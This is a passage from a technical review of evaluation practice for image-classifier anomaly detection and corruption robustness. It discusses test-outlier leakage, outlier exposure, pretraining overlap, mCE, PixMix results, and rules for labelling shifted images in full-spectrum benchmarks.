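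$$\lVert \Delta_t \rVert \, (1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

The average cosine was 0.91 for inputs that hide class identity and 0.42 for inputs that reveal it, so the detector keeps roughly 91% and 42% of the separation, respectively. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured inflation.

Adding more outlier datasets reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. When the distances were in class order, inflation on ImageNet fell from 13.7 points with one other dataset to 8.3 with four. It was still falling at four, so we don't know how far a larger collection would reduce it.

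Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's designated validation set did not noticeably inflate AUROC, which was 89.40% on ImageNet and 80.74% on CIFAR-100, compared with 89.41% and 80.73% when the other test datasets determined the constant. However, tuning the constant gained very little. VarRatio, which has no such constant, scored only 0.3 points lower on ImageNet and slightly higher on CIFAR-100. The preprint didn't test ODIN, which has two constants, so its finding for one constant may not extend to ODIN.

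The preprint is new and covers only two benchmarks. Its most dramatic result shows the risk of fitting a flexible detector on the same outliers it will be tested on. It isn't an estimate of how inflated published results are, because many detectors have only one or two constants to set, and anyone who follows OpenOOD v1.5 already sets them on separate images.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives some independent support for keeping test outliers out of tuning. It restricted the Mahalanobis detector to the directions in feature space that worked best on the test outliers. This removed much of the error on iNaturalist and Textures, but the best directions depended heavily on the outlier dataset, so nobody could have picked them from known images alone.

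One way to avoid outliers altogether is to retrain the classifier on some of its own classes and tune on the ones left out. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* tried this on CIFAR-100, but the chosen constant varied by a factor of ten depending on which classes were left out, and the resulting detector did worse than VarRatio.

### Training on outliers like those in the test

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2019, shows the classifier outliers during training. The network learns to label known images as usual, and to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it sees an outlier. As *AOE* writes it, the loss for a known image $x$ with label $y$ and an outlier $x'$ is

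$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y(x) + \alpha \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, p(x')\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, p\big) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k - \log K$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the outliers count. With three breeds, an outlier that gets probabilities of 96%, 2% and 2% adds 1.52 to the loss (before multiplying by $\alpha$), while one that gets 40%, 30% and 30% adds only 0.01. Training therefore lowers the top probability for outliers, which is what MSP measures.

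If the test outliers show the same classes as the training outliers, the task becomes ordinary classification with an extra class, "outlier". The first version of OpenOOD had this fault. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues require training and test outliers to have no classes in common. They built a training set for the CIFAR benchmarks, called TIN-597, as follows:

1. Start with the 1,000 ImageNet classes and remove the 200 that belong to Tiny ImageNet, since Tiny ImageNet is a test dataset.
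2. Remove 203 more classes that WordNet relates to CIFAR classes, leaving 597.

OpenOOD v1.5 uses the other 800 ImageNet classes as training outliers for ImageNet-200. It provides no training outliers for ImageNet-1K because images that don't overlap with the test outliers are hard to find.

Results for individual datasets show that separate classes may not be enough. *AOE* lists these results for CIFAR-100 classifiers, with TIN-597 as the training outliers, and compares outlier exposure with VOS, which generates artificial outliers in feature space and so needs no outlier images.

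| Test outliers | Outlier exposure, AUROC | VOS, AUROC | Outlier exposure, anomalies accepted | VOS, anomalies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.89% | 82.73% | 0.2% | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.70% | 79.14% | 61.3% | 59.2% |
| SVHN | 84.37% | 84.23% | 51.8% | 47.2% |
| Places365 | 78.39% | 80.34% | 58.3% | 56.4% |

(The shares of anomalies accepted are at the threshold that keeps 95% of known images.)

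Outlier exposure is nearly perfect on Tiny ImageNet and slightly worse than VOS on CIFAR-10. OpenOOD averages these two datasets as its near outliers for CIFAR-100, which gives outlier exposure 88.3% and VOS 80.9%. Outlier exposure's whole lead comes from Tiny ImageNet, which shares a source with its training outliers, so the averages alone would mislead a reader into thinking it is much better at detecting near outliers in general.

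Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that training on outliers helps mainly when they resemble the test outliers. The two sets could share content or some trace of their source. Tiny ImageNet and TIN-597 both come from ImageNet, while the CIFAR images come from a different collection, so the network could reject many test outliers by recognising ImageNet pictures. Shrunken ImageNet pictures of CIFAR-100 classes would be a useful control here too.

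Results for ImageNet-200 fit the idea that the source matters. There, the known images, the training outliers and SSB-hard all come from ImageNet or its larger parent collection, so a detector can't use the source to tell known images from outliers. Outlier exposure has an AUROC of 82.1% on SSB-hard, only 2.5 points above VOS. This small gap is weak evidence, because SSB-hard is also difficult for other reasons.

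Training on outliers from one source can still improve detection of outliers from other sources. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, outlier exposure has an AUROC of 90.5% on CIFAR-100, against 86.6% for VOS. It is sensible to train on outliers from one collection, test on outliers of different classes from other collections, and report results for each test dataset separately.

Some methods openly use the test outliers. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes few-shot outlier exposure, which assumes that a few labelled images from the test outlier dataset are available during training. This is reasonable when developers know what outliers to expect; the developer of the dog-breed app, for example, can easily collect ten photographs of wolves. But the results belong in a separate table from those of detectors trained and tuned without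 the test dataset.

### When pretraining included the unknown classes

For a dog-breed classifier, a wolf counts as an anomaly even if pretraining included thousands of labelled wolves. But the network may have learned features from those wolves that make new ones easy to detect, an advantage it won't have with an animal that was absent from pretraining.

A small experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* shows why test outliers should be kept out of training. A ResNet-18 trained to recognise only airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy, but it gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of just 54% on dogs. Nothing in the training required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats. Had it seen labelled dogs in pretraining, it would probably have learned features that separate the two, and the same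 test would have looked much easier.

For networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, an evaluator can at least compare the pretraining classes with the outlier classes. ImageNet-21K contains every class in SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that pretraining on ImageNet-21K sharply raises AUROC on ImageNet-OOD but hardly changes accuracy on the known classes. We would expect this if the gain came from familiarity with the outliers, though pretraining on more varied images could also improve the features in general.

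Outliers from outside ImageNet-21K help to distinguish these explanations. If pretraining improves the features in general, detection should improve on both kinds of outlier. If familiarity is the cause, the improvement should be larger on outliers from ImageNet-21K. The comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues points towards familiarity, since EVA02-L and DINOv3 scored about the same on NINCO but 18 points apart on SSB-hard. A stronger test would compare two networks that differ only in whether their pretraining included the outlier classes.

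Pretraining on web images makes it much harder to check for overlap between the training data and the test outliers. The images may have captions but no class labels, and a caption such as "our trip to the zoo" doesn't mention the wolf in the picture. Sometimes the images aren't public either, as with CLIP. Using NINCO doesn't solve this problem, because photographs of its fur seals and donuts are common on the web. Evaluators can confirm that a network has seen a class by finding examples in its training data, but they can rarely rule it out.

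This makes it hard to interpret the good results of such networks. Zhang and colleagues compared three vision transformers of the same size on their ImageNet-1K benchmark. DINOv2 with a trained classification layer beat the ordinary ImageNet classifier on both near and far outliers. CLIP also beat it on far outliers but had mixed results on near ones. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from familiarity with the outlier classes.

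*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests pretrained networks under the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol, with ImageNet-200 as the known classes and SSB-hard and NINCO as the outliers. The protocol keeps validation and training outliers separate from test outliers, but it does not apply this rule to pretraining data. Using ImageNet-200 adds another risk, because a network pretrained on all of ImageNet-1K has also been trained on 800 classes beyond the known ones, and some of these may closely resemble the test outliers.

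Pretraining doesn't make detection trivial, though. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that larger models and more data don't fix the underlying problem, and that even ViT-G/14, a very large transformer pretrained without labels on a web-scale image dataset, fails in the same ways.

How much the overlap matters depends on the purpose of the test. The dog-breed app will mostly receive pictures of common things, so a test with familiar outliers is realistic, and users benefit if pretraining helps the app reject wolves and cats. Such a test is a poor guide for finding new species or new kinds of defect, which may not appear in any earlier collection. For that purpose, the best outliers are things that nobody had photographed when the pretraining images were collected, such as a product released later. There won't be many of these, so the results will have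 wide margins of error. In either case, it is useful to name the pretraining dataset next to every result and to report results separately for outliers that certainly overlap with it.

### Augmentations that resemble the test corruptions

Corruption benchmarks have the same weakness. Researchers are asked not to train on ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types, but data augmentation, which alters training images to make the classifier more robust, can avoid those types and still use very similar ones. For example, Gaussian blur isn't one of the 15 types, but it looks much like defocus blur, which is. A classifier trained on images with Gaussian blur may do well on defocus blur without becoming any more robust to snow or fog.

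An average score can make it hard to tell whether a classifier improved because its training images resembled the test images. Zhang and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers with several augmentation methods, then measured accuracy on clean images and on a mixture of clean, corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes. StyleAugment, which changes the style of the training images, lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.2% to 74.7% but raised it on the mixture from 54.4% to 55.4%. The mixture includes ImageNet-R, whose images show known classes in other styles. The average over the mixture doesn't show whether the gain came from training on restyled images or from a more general robustness that also helps with noise and blur.

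Separate results for each corruption type would show where an augmentation helps. Before testing, the evaluator should list the corruptions that resemble something in the training recipe, then report those apart from the others. If accuracy improves only on the similar ones, training has prepared the classifier for particular corruptions. Gains on the dissimilar ones are better evidence that it will handle unforeseen corruptions. This grouping involves some judgement, since two corruptions can look alike to a person but affect a network differently. A more direct check is to retrain the classifier without the suspect augmentation and see which corruption types it then classifies less accurately.

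As with outliers, preparing for the corruptions in the test isn't always a mistake. If a factory camera produces motion blur and nothing else, training on motion blur is the obvious choice. The evaluator should then claim robustness to motion blur, not to corruption in general.

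## Reporting anomaly detection beside corruption robustness

The easiest way to combine the two benchmarks is to train one classifier, run each test on it separately and report both results in one table. The anomaly test gives an AUROC from clean images and outliers, and the robustness test gives an error rate on corrupted images. Neither test changes, so the results stay comparable with earlier papers. The table can reveal when a training method improves one result but worsens the other.

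### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so a plain average over ImageNet-C would depend heavily on the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an older and weaker network. If $E_{s,c}^f$ is the share of images that classifier $f$ mislabels under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error (CE) and its mean (mCE) are

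$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \text{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15} \sum_{c} \text{CE}_c^f$$

Papers multiply the result by 100, so AlexNet has an mCE of 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured 76.7 for a ResNet-50, which means it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it mislabels 76.7% of corrupted images. SqueezeNet, a very small network, scores 104.4.

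The division also gives more weight to improvements on corruptions where AlexNet's error is lower. Suppose AlexNet's average error is 90% under a type of noise and 60% under changed brightness. If a new classifier lowers the error by 9 points on each, CE falls by 10 points for the noise and 15 for the brightness. On the CIFAR versions of the benchmark, papers usually skip the division, so "mCE" is an ordinary error rate.

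A classifier that makes fewer errors on clean images will tend to have a lower mCE even if corruption hurts it just as much. To separate the two effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts the clean error from every term:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s} \big(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s} \big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

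By this measure, ResNets were no more robust than AlexNet, and perhaps slightly less so. Few tables include the relative version, but readers can make a similar check if there is a column for clean error.

### Training methods that help one test and hurt the other

Chun, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, reported corruption robustness and anomaly detection in one table for CIFAR-100. They trained a large network with various regularisation methods, which are changes to training meant to help a classifier generalise. Mixup, for example, blends two training images and their labels. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. The anomaly column shows the error rate of an MSP detector at its best threshold. Lower is better in every column.

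| Training method | Clean error | Corruption error | Anomaly detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.45% | 45.11% | 18.05% |
| Mixup | 15.63% | 42.81% | 39.09% |
| CutMix | 14.23% | 49.83% | 10.95% |
| Gaussian noise added to images | 19.49% | 42.01% | 25.16% |
| Mixup, ShakeDrop and label smoothing | 14.79% | 40.32% | 18.54% |

(ShakeDrop randomly disturbs the network's layers during training, and label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower one.)

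Mixup and CutMix both reduce clean error, but Mixup improves corruption robustness and more than doubles detection error, while CutMix worsens corruption robustness and reduces detection error. An evaluator who looked only at clean accuracy would recommend either method without seeing these tradeoffs.

Chun and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion, arguing that good combinations of methods that need little computation improve robustness and uncertainty estimates overall. The last row of the table partly supports this, since corruption error falls by almost 5 points while detection error rises by only half a point. Still, none of the 21 alternatives they trained beats ordinary training on both measures. The choice of outliers is also a weakness. Two of the seven sets are random noise, and others are the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images that contain artefacts, so part of CutMix's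 advantage might come from detecting those artefacts.

### PixMix

Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PIXMIX*, set out to find a training method that improves everything at once. PixMix is a form of data augmentation that mixes training photographs with intricate pictures. The collection consists of 14,230 fractals from the art site DeviantArt and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are pictures that strongly activate particular parts of a network. For each training image, the procedure is:

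1. Half the time, apply a standard augmentation such as a rotation.
2. Choose a random number of mixing rounds, from none to four.
3. In each round, take either a freshly augmented copy of the original image or a picture from the collection, and mix it into the current image.
4. Train the classifier to give the result the original label.

Mixing a picture $m$ into the current image $x$ produces either $ax + bm$ or $x^a m^b$, where $a$ and $b$ are random and need not add up to one. The label stays the same, so a beagle with a fractal mixed into it is still labeled "beagle".

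Hendrycks and colleagues report that anomalies became easier to detect. They note that this method could easily have made detection worse, since it teaches the network to assign known classes to very odd-looking pictures.

Their tables have columns for corruption error and anomaly AUROC, plus three others:

- Consistency is how often the predicted label changes along a sequence of slightly altered copies of an image, for example as it gradually tilts or brightens.
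- Adversarial error is the error rate when an attacker who knows the network may change each pixel value by up to 2/255.
- Calibration error is the typical gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy. Of ten images labelled with 70% confidence, about seven should be right.

The anomaly column gives the average AUROC over seven outlier datasets: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (every value is either −1 or 1), coloured blobs, Textures, SVHN, LSUN and Places69, which contains 69 kinds of scene. The anomaly score was presumably MSP, since the task description cites Hendrycks and Gimpel.

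| Training method | CIFAR-100 corruption error | CIFAR-100 anomaly AUROC | ImageNet mCE | ImageNet anomaly AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.0 | 77.7 | 78.2 | 79.7 |
| Mixup | 48.0 | 71.7 | 72.7 | 72.2 |
| CutMix | 51.5 | 74.4 | 77.8 | 78.4 |
| AugMix | 35.4 | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 51.5 | 90.3 | not tested | not tested |
| PixMix | 30.5 | 89.3 | 65.8 | 85.7 |

Mixup again improves corruption error and worsens anomaly detection. Outlier exposure, which trains on a collection of outliers, has the best AUROC on CIFAR-100 but doesn't reduce corruption error. (A second table in the paper gives its corruption error as 50.3 instead of 51.5, still no better than the baseline.) PixMix improves both results on both datasets. It also improves the other three measures on CIFAR-100, although reducing adversarial error from 97% to 93% is of little practical use.

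PixMix's lower corruption error comes from more than better accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-100, the baseline's error rises almost 29 points, from 21.3% on clean images to 50.0% on corrupted ones. With PixMix, it rises about 10 points, from 20.3% to 30.5%.

CutMix lowers the AUROC here, whereas Chun and colleagues found that it greatly reduced detection error. Both groups used CIFAR-100, but with different networks, outliers and metrics, so we shouldn't describe CutMix as simply good or bad for anomaly detection.

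### Where PixMix's gains come from

Most of the gain on CIFAR-100 remains without the fractals and feature visualisations. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a version that mixes each image only with augmented copies of itself. It achieved about four fifths of the full improvement in corruption error, reaching 34.1%, and three quarters of the improvement in AUROC, reaching 86.5%. The fractals and feature visualisations matter more for calibration, where the error on corrupted images falls from 31.2% to 15.5% without them and to 8.1% with them.

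The gain on ImageNet-C is uneven too. These are averages of the published CE values in each group of corruptions:

| Group | Baseline | PixMix | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 types) | 79.3 | 52.0 | 27.3 |
| Blur (4 types) | 82.5 | 78.8 | 3.8 |
| Weather (4 types) | 72.3 | 60.0 | 12.3 |
| Digital (4 types) | 79.3 | 69.3 | 10.0 |

The three noise types account for 44% of the total improvement and the four blur types for only 8%. Someone whose camera mostly produces motion blur would gain much less than the headline figure.

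The anomaly average hides a similar imbalance, at least in one experiment. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier for the 365 kinds of scene in Places365 and published the AUROC for each outlier dataset:

| Outlier dataset | Baseline | Outlier exposure | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.2 | 93.5 | 100.0 |
| Rademacher noise | 47.7 | 90.2 | 100.0 |
| Blobs | 41.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
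| Textures | 66.6 | 91.4 | 80.3 |
| SVHN | 96.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet | 63.0 | 86.5 | 71.5 |
| Places69 | 61.5 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| Average | 64.2 | 89.2 | 87.6 |

The three synthetic datasets account for 84% of PixMix's gain. Without them, the averages would be 71.9 for the baseline, 78.4 for PixMix and 85.3 for outlier exposure, so PixMix would be about 7 points behind outlier exposure instead of less than 2. On Places69, which contains unfamiliar kinds of scenes and comes closest to a near-outlier test, PixMix gains less than a point.

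The same may be true of the ImageNet result. An average gain of 6 points over seven datasets is 42 points in total, which could come from a gain of 14 points on each of the three synthetic datasets and no change on the photographs.

### The same augmentation in OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues tested PixMix, AugMix and four other augmentations on outliers that include no synthetic images. The table shows AUROC on near and far outliers for ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50.

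| Training method | MSP, near | MSP, far | ASH, near | ASH, far | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.02 | 85.23 | 78.17 | 95.74 | 76.18 |
| PixMix | 76.86 | 85.63 | 78.92 | 92.17 | 77.44 |
| AugMix | 77.49 | 86.67 | 82.16 | 96.05 | 77.63 |

With MSP, PixMix raises AUROC by 0.84 points on near outliers and 0.40 points on far outliers. Averaged over the five datasets, the gain is about 0.6 points, a tenth of the 6-point gain in the original paper. With ASH, PixMix lowers AUROC on far outliers by more than 3 points.

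The different outliers are the likelier explanation for the smaller gain with MSP. Textures is the only outlier dataset that the two tests share, and OpenOOD replaces noise, blobs, house numbers and scenes with SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O. The classifiers are probably not the reason, because Zhang and colleagues used official checkpoints where they could, and their PixMix classifier has the same accuracy, to the nearest tenth of a point, as the one Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

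The loss with ASH needs a different explanation, because MSP gained slightly on the same far outliers. ASH edits the network's activations, so its performance depends on their distribution, which augmentation can change. Krumpl and colleagues found that ASH and ReAct work best, or nearly best, on the ordinary ResNet-50, and suggest that these detectors are over-specialised to it. But the effect isn't consistent. On ImageNet-200, PixMix raises ASH's far score from 93.90 to 95.01 and lowers its near score from 82.38 to 81.36.

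Zhang and colleagues conclude that augmentations help with anomaly detection in many cases. AugMix supports this conclusion, improving all ten AUROC values they report for it when only clean images count as ID. The other augmentations are less reliable. On near outliers for ImageNet-200, four of the six augmentations make MSP worse and five make ASH worse.

AugMix also beats PixMix in every ImageNet-1K comparison, which reverses the order in the original paper. The reversal may be due to differences between the AugMix classifiers. Hendrycks and colleagues trained theirs without AugMix's loss for rewarding similar predictions on different distorted copies of an image, because using it takes at least three times as much memory. The AugMix classifier in OpenOOD is slightly more accurate than theirs, so it may well have been trained with this loss.

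### Work from 2025 and 2026

Data augmentation remains a dominant approach to corruption robustness, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), and results have continued to improve. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) combined artificially generated training images with style transfer, which repaints a picture in the style of another. They report 74.9% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, an error of 25.1%. The error for PixMix is 30.5%, but the two figures come from separate experiments.

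Better corruption robustness doesn't guarantee better anomaly detection. The PixMix paper also tested an augmentation called EDSR, which distorts training images with a second, deliberately noisy network. Its ImageNet mCE of 65.4 is slightly better than PixMix's 65.8, but its anomaly AUROC is 71.7%, 8 points below the baseline. Anyone who adopts a new augmentation for its corruption results should therefore also test anomaly detection.

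Krumpl and colleagues give the broadest recent view of how training affects detection. They tested 56 ResNet-50 classifiers, including ones trained with AugMix and PixMix, but compared detection with accuracy on clean images rather than with corruption error. Detection improved with accuracy among classifiers less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 (a rank correlation of 0.38) and declined very slightly among the more accurate ones (−0.08).

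In the same experiment, the type of outlier explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of training recipe and detector explained another 21%, far more than either did alone. An anomaly column based on a single detector may therefore mislead anyone who plans to use another. Three detectors of different kinds, such as MSP, nearest neighbours and ASH, would give a much better idea of whether a new augmentation helps in general.

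### Pareto comparisons and composite scores

When a table has several columns, one method is rarely best on all of them. A cautious way to compare two methods is to check whether one dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every column and better on at least one. A method that no other dominates is Pareto-optimal. On the CIFAR-100 columns above, PixMix dominates every other method except outlier exposure, which has a higher AUROC.

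Pareto-optimality is a weak distinction. Any method with the single best score in a column is Pareto-optimal, so outlier exposure qualifies here even though it does not reduce corruption error. Adding columns also makes it rarer for one method to dominate another. AutoAugment, which searches for accurate combinations of augmentations, is worse than PixMix on both corruption error (47.0%) and AUROC (80.4%). But its clean error is 19.6%, compared with 20.3% for PixMix, so PixMix no longer dominates it once the table includes clean error.

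Hendrycks and colleagues call PixMix "near Pareto-optimal" because it usually comes first and occasionally second. Their more useful claim is that it beats the baseline on every measure, which they call a Pareto improvement. In the OpenOOD results, PixMix improves on ordinary training in both MSP columns but does worse on ASH's far score, so whether the claim holds there depends on which columns are included. The 0.40-point gain with MSP is also small and comes from a single classifier for each method, so another training run might reverse it.

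A composite score avoids these undecided comparisons by combining the columns into one number, but the ranking can depend on arbitrary choices, such as how each metric is scaled. On CIFAR-100, if each method's score is the average of its accuracy on corrupted images and its AUROC, Mixup narrowly leads CutMix, with (52.0 + 71.7)/2 = 61.85 against (48.5 + 74.4)/2 = 61.45. But an AUROC of 50% is chance, so it would be just as reasonable to rescale AUROC so that chance is 0 and perfect detection is 100. The AUROCs then become 43.4 for Mixup and 48.8 for CutMix, and CutMix leads by 48.65 to 47.70.

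Neither composite shows, either, that Mixup and CutMix detect anomalies less well than the baseline. An average that included ImageNet's mCE would be even harder to interpret, because mCE is a ratio to AlexNet's errors, not a share of images. A composite makes sense when its weights come from an actual application, for instance from the relative harm of a wrong answer and a needless rejection. Otherwise it is better to report the scores in separate columns and let readers weigh them.

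### What separate columns leave out

Even a complete set of columns doesn't show what the detector does with corrupted images, because the anomaly test compares anomalies with clean images of known classes, and the corruption test makes the classifier label every image. Suppose a CIFAR-100 classifier with PixMix's results labels 695 of 1,000 corrupted images correctly and 305 wrongly, and we try two detectors on those images.

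| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, clean images against anomalies | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Corruption error | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| Correctly labelled corrupted images accepted | 695 of 695 | 0 of 695 |
| Wrongly labelled corrupted images accepted | 0 of 305 | 305 of 305 |

On corrupted images, the system gives no wrong answers with detector A and only wrong answers with detector B. Real detectors will fall somewhere in between, but the two columns the benchmarks report don't show where.

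Krumpl and colleagues found a large difference of this kind on clean images when they compared MSP with GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from several layers of the network. With only correctly classified known images, the two had similar AUROCs against anomalies, 90.7% for MSP and 89.7% for GRAM. With only misclassified known images, MSP's AUROC fell to 67.7%, while GRAM's stayed at 89.7%. Corruption causes more misclassifications, so the two detectors may score a set of blurred photographs very differently. MSP's low scores for misclassified images are a fault when the aim is to find new classes but an advantage when it is to avoid wrong answers.

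The calibration column provides part of the missing information, because the CIFAR tables in the PixMix paper report calibration error on corrupted images. If the detector is MSP, a low calibration error makes an outcome like detector B's very unlikely. But a classifier that gave every corrupted image a confidence of 69.5% would be perfectly calibrated at this error rate, even though its scores could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error is also computed from the softmax probabilities, so it may be a poor guide to a detector that uses distances between features.

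Collecting the missing information takes little extra computation for many detectors, because the corruption test already runs every corrupted image through the network. An evaluator can save each image's anomaly score next to the predicted and correct labels, then apply the threshold that accepts 95% of clean images. For each corruption type and severity, this gives the share of correctly classified images that the detector rejects and the share of misclassified images that it accepts.

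## Adding corrupted images to the anomaly test

The evaluator can also add corrupted images to the anomaly test. AUROC compares two groups, so each corrupted image of a known class must be labeled either ID or anomalous. Papers do this in three ways, and a detector that looks excellent under one can look poor under another.

### Three ways to label a blurred beagle

One rule, which we can call the appearance rule, counts a blurred beagle as an anomaly because it looks unlike the training images. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) reports that earlier work either left such images out of the test or treated them as anomalies. The best argument for this rule is that a change in appearance is often an early sign of trouble. If a hospital's scanner develops a fault, someone should check it, even while the classifier still labels most scans correctly. The rule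 rewards a detector for reacting to blur, noise or style, whether or not they affect the classifier's answer.

Under the class rule, the blurred beagle is an ID image because "beagle" is on the label list. Full-spectrum tests follow this rule. Yang, Zhou and Liu argue that treating shifted images as anomalies contradicts machine learning's aim of generalising beyond the training data. Zhang and colleagues add that a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call an odd-looking dog something new. They also point out that a system usually withholds its answer when the detector rejects an image, so a detector that rejects shifted images wastes any robustness the classifier has. The class rule rewards a detector for ignoring appearance, but it also rewards the detector for accepting a blurred beagle that the classifier mislabels as a basset.

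Under the correctness rule, the blurred beagle is ID if the classifier labels it correctly and an anomaly if it doesn't. Wolves and cars are always anomalies, since any breed label is wrong for them. This rule suits an evaluator who wants to avoid wrong answers, but which images count as anomalies depends on the classifier, so two classifiers are no longer evaluated on the same test.

A small example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose a test has 100 clean beagles, all labelled correctly, 100 blurred beagles, half of them labelled correctly, and 100 wolves. Three imaginary detectors give a score of 1 to the images they accept and 0 to the rest. Their AUROCs are:

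| The detector accepts | Appearance rule | Class rule | Correctness rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean beagles only | 100% | 75% | 83% |
| all beagles | 75% | 100% | 83% |
| correctly labelled beagles | 88% | 88% | 100% |

Each detector is perfect under one rule and makes errors under the other two. The effect is just as large with real detectors. In the ImageNet-OOD study, Yang and colleagues tested detectors on corrupted images from ImageNet-C and images of new classes from ImageNet-OOD, and averaged the results over 13 classifiers. MSP had an AUROC of 55.5% under the class rule and 80.8% under the correctness rule.

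### Digits from different sources

Yang, Zhou and Liu built three benchmarks around the class rule. The simplest uses a classifier trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Its ID test images are 10,000 MNIST digits, 9,298 handwritten digits from USPS and 26,032 house numbers from SVHN. The house numbers count as shifted ID images because they show the digits 0 to 9, although SVHN is a standard outlier dataset for CIFAR classifiers.

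The hardest anomalies for MSP in this benchmark are the notMNIST letters, which have a background much like MNIST's. With only MNIST digits as ID data, MSP has an AUROC of 88.8% on these letters. Adding the house numbers and USPS digits to the ID data lowers the AUROC to 32.5%, which means a random letter gets a higher MSP score than a random digit about two times in three.

They also tried a score that almost ignores what a picture shows. It uses only the means and standard deviations of the network's first-layer activations, which mostly reflect style, and measures how typical they are of the training images. On the ordinary MNIST test, this score has an AUROC of at least 99.7% on every outlier dataset, well above MSP on the letters. A detector can therefore score almost perfectly on that test by rejecting whatever doesn't look like MNIST, but it would also reject house numbers, even though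 they are digits.

Their own detector, SEM, tries to remove this sensitivity to style. It assumes that an image's features $x$ consist of a part $x_s$ that depends on content and a part $x_n$ that depends on style, and that the two are independent. Then $p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$, and the score is

$$\log p(x_s) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

The last layer supplies $p(x)$ and the first-layer statistics supply $p(x_n)$. An unusual style lowers both terms, which should cancel much of its effect. On the letters, SEM raises the full-spectrum AUROC to 96.7%. The gain is much smaller for CIFAR-10 photographs with near outliers, where SEM scores 75.7% and the Mahalanobis detector 72.5%. The digit results may be somewhat optimistic, because the published settings are those that performed best on the digit benchmark.

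The third benchmark is closer to a real use. The classifier detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source, and the shifted ID images are 375 chest X-rays from two others. The near outliers are CT scans and X-rays of bones. MSP has an average AUROC of 21.7% on them, so it usually scores these outliers higher than chest X-rays. Without a matching result for the original source alone, we can't tell how much of this comes from the change of hospital. But a detector that rejected most chest X-rays from other hospitals would be useless outside the one where it was developed.

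### OpenOOD's full-spectrum test

The full-spectrum test in OpenOOD v1.5 applies the class rule to ImageNet classifiers. Zhang and colleagues keep the outlier datasets of the ordinary test and add three sets of shifted images to the ID side:

- 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, drawn evenly from the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity
- all of ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the ImageNet classes in other styles, such as cartoons
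- all of ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs of the 1,000 classes

The code repository, OpenOOD (2022), lists the same three sets for ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K.

On ImageNet-1K with near outliers, most detectors lose more than 10 points of AUROC when shifted images are counted as in-distribution (ID). MSP, for example, falls from 76.02% to 60.79%. The trend is similar for far outliers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing detectors are sensitive to covariate shift and likely to flag shifted ID images as anomalies.

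MOS loses the least, falling from 72.85% to 66.17%. This method changes the training as well as the score. It sorts the classes into groups, adds a "none of these" option to each group, and treats an image as an anomaly if that option looks likely in every group. MOS is about three points worse than MSP on clean images in both AUROC and classification accuracy, so one could not have predicted from the ordinary test that it would do better here.

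### Splitting a pooled AUROC into its parts

The fall from 76.02% to 60.79% understates how badly MSP does on the shifted images, because nearly half of the ID images are still clean. AUROC counts pairs of one ID image and one anomaly, and every ID image takes part in the same number of pairs. If the ID side has $n$ images in several groups, with $n_g$ images in group $g$, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, \text{AUROC}_g$$

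The same weights apply to each outlier dataset, so the formula also holds for the average over the near outliers.

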